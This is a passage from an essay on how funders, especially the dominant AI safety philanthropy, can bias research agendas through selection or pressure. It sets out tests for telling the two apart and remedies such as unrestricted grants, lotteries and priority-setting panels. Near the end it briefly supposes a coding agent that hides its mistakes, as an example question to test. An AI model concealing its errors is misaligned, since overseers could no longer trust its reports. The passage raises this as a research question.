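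This matters more when a field has few other funders. Medicine has many besides the Parkinson's charity, whereas most of the philanthropy in AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving overlooks a question, there may be nobody else to fund work on that question. AI companies have their own safety teams and different blind spots, but a danger that interests neither a company nor a worried philanthropist could still go unstudied by both.

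Favouring a method can also be good for a field. If the groups that find harm 60% of the time use a bad questionnaire, a funder that backs their rivals improves the literature. A reasonable test is whether the funder would still support the method if it started giving the opposite answer. The drug companies failed this test when they cancelled Winkle's contracts after his work became more rigorous.

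### Telling selection from pressure

If a funder only selects researchers, their work should look much the same before and after they receive the money, but if it pressures them, their topics or conclusions should change. Suppose company-funded researchers find harm in 20% of their studies, compared with 40% for other researchers. If the funded researchers also found harm in 20% of their studies in the five years before their first grant, selection explains the gap. If they found it in 40% during those years, something changed their work, and the funding is an obvious possible cause.

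A comparison of researchers' work before and after a grant has to start well before the grant, because people may adjust their work to win it. It also has to include similar researchers who got no money, in case the whole field was changing. The best comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed out. If a funder used a lottery to choose between equally good proposals, only chance would determine who got the money.

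When the FTX Foundation collapsed in 2022, its grantees no longer had any reason to please it. A researcher could look for the funder's influence by comparing the subjects they wrote about before and after the collapse, though some would have changed subject simply because they had run out of money or found a new funder. If organisations published fewer criticisms of a funder in the months before a grant renewal than in the months after it, that might also be a sign of pressure.

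None of these tests would detect a topic that a researcher had avoided throughout their career. Anonymous surveys could help by asking researchers which questions they had dropped and why. Asking what colleagues avoid might produce franker answers than asking people about themselves, though it would also collect gossip.

### Remedies aimed at the agenda

Unrestricted core funding, which an organisation can spend as it likes, is the simplest remedy for pressure over topics. A group with such a grant can drop a dull project or follow up a surprising result without asking permission. However, unrestricted funding does not prevent a funder from selecting which groups to support. If the AI company in the first example had given unrestricted grants to the five favoured groups, and those groups had used the money to triple their output, the share of studies finding harm would still have fallen to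 30%.

A second funder could respond by paying for another 100 studies. The result depends on how it chooses the groups:

| How the second funder chooses | Studies by groups that find harm 20% of the time | Studies by groups that find harm 60% of the time | Share of all studies finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second funder | 150 | 50 | 30% |
| Backs the most productive groups | 250 | 50 | 27% |
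| Splits the money evenly, as a lottery would on average | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Backs only the groups the company left out | 150 | 150 | 40% |

Rewarding productivity makes the bias worse, as in Holman and Bruner's model. Ignoring the company-funded studies would make all ten groups look equally productive, which leads to the even split. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* similarly recommends that universities not count industry funding as a sign of good performance. It also suggests that companies fund organisations instead of named individuals, so that the money adds less to any one person's prestige.

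A lottery only dilutes the bias, but the funder doesn't need to know which groups a company has favoured to use one. Most proposals for research lotteries remove weak applications before the draw. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto think the idea is worth exploring but want more modelling of its drawbacks first. An AI safety funder could try it cheaply by reserving a tenth of its budget for a draw among applications that its reviewers rated good but did not choose.

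Funding the neglected groups restores the original balance, which may not have been right. It can also be expensive, since companies may have neglected a method partly because of its cost, as with the heart drugs. This remedy makes most sense when two methods regularly disagree and nobody knows which is better. In AI safety, a funder that expects catastrophe could set aside money for competent researchers who think the danger is exaggerated, and let someone else choose them.

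Outsiders can also help choose the research questions. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a medical condition, usually ten. Patients often care about things that companies have little reason to study, such as how to live with a treatment's side effects. An equivalent for AI could include people who use the models at work, security specialists and critics of the existing funders.

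Such a list would record the questions people wanted answered, so readers could see which research was missing, which they can't do now. If a question had attracted no proposals after two years, they could ask whether it was too hard, too expensive or too awkward for funders. However, the list would not oblige anyone to fund anything, and the public can't easily name a danger that nobody has experienced.

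Extra studies on both sides may also be less useful than one study that both sides accept. The heart drug dispute ended when researchers counted deaths in a large randomised trial, in which many company-funded scientists played leading roles. Companies had selected these scientists without making them dishonest, so they could help to prove themselves wrong. AI safety researchers can't settle disputes about the largest risks this way, because they would have to wait for a catastrophe to learn which method was better. For smaller questions, such as whether a coding agent hides its mistakes, a funder could pay rival groups to design one test together and state in advance which results would change their minds.
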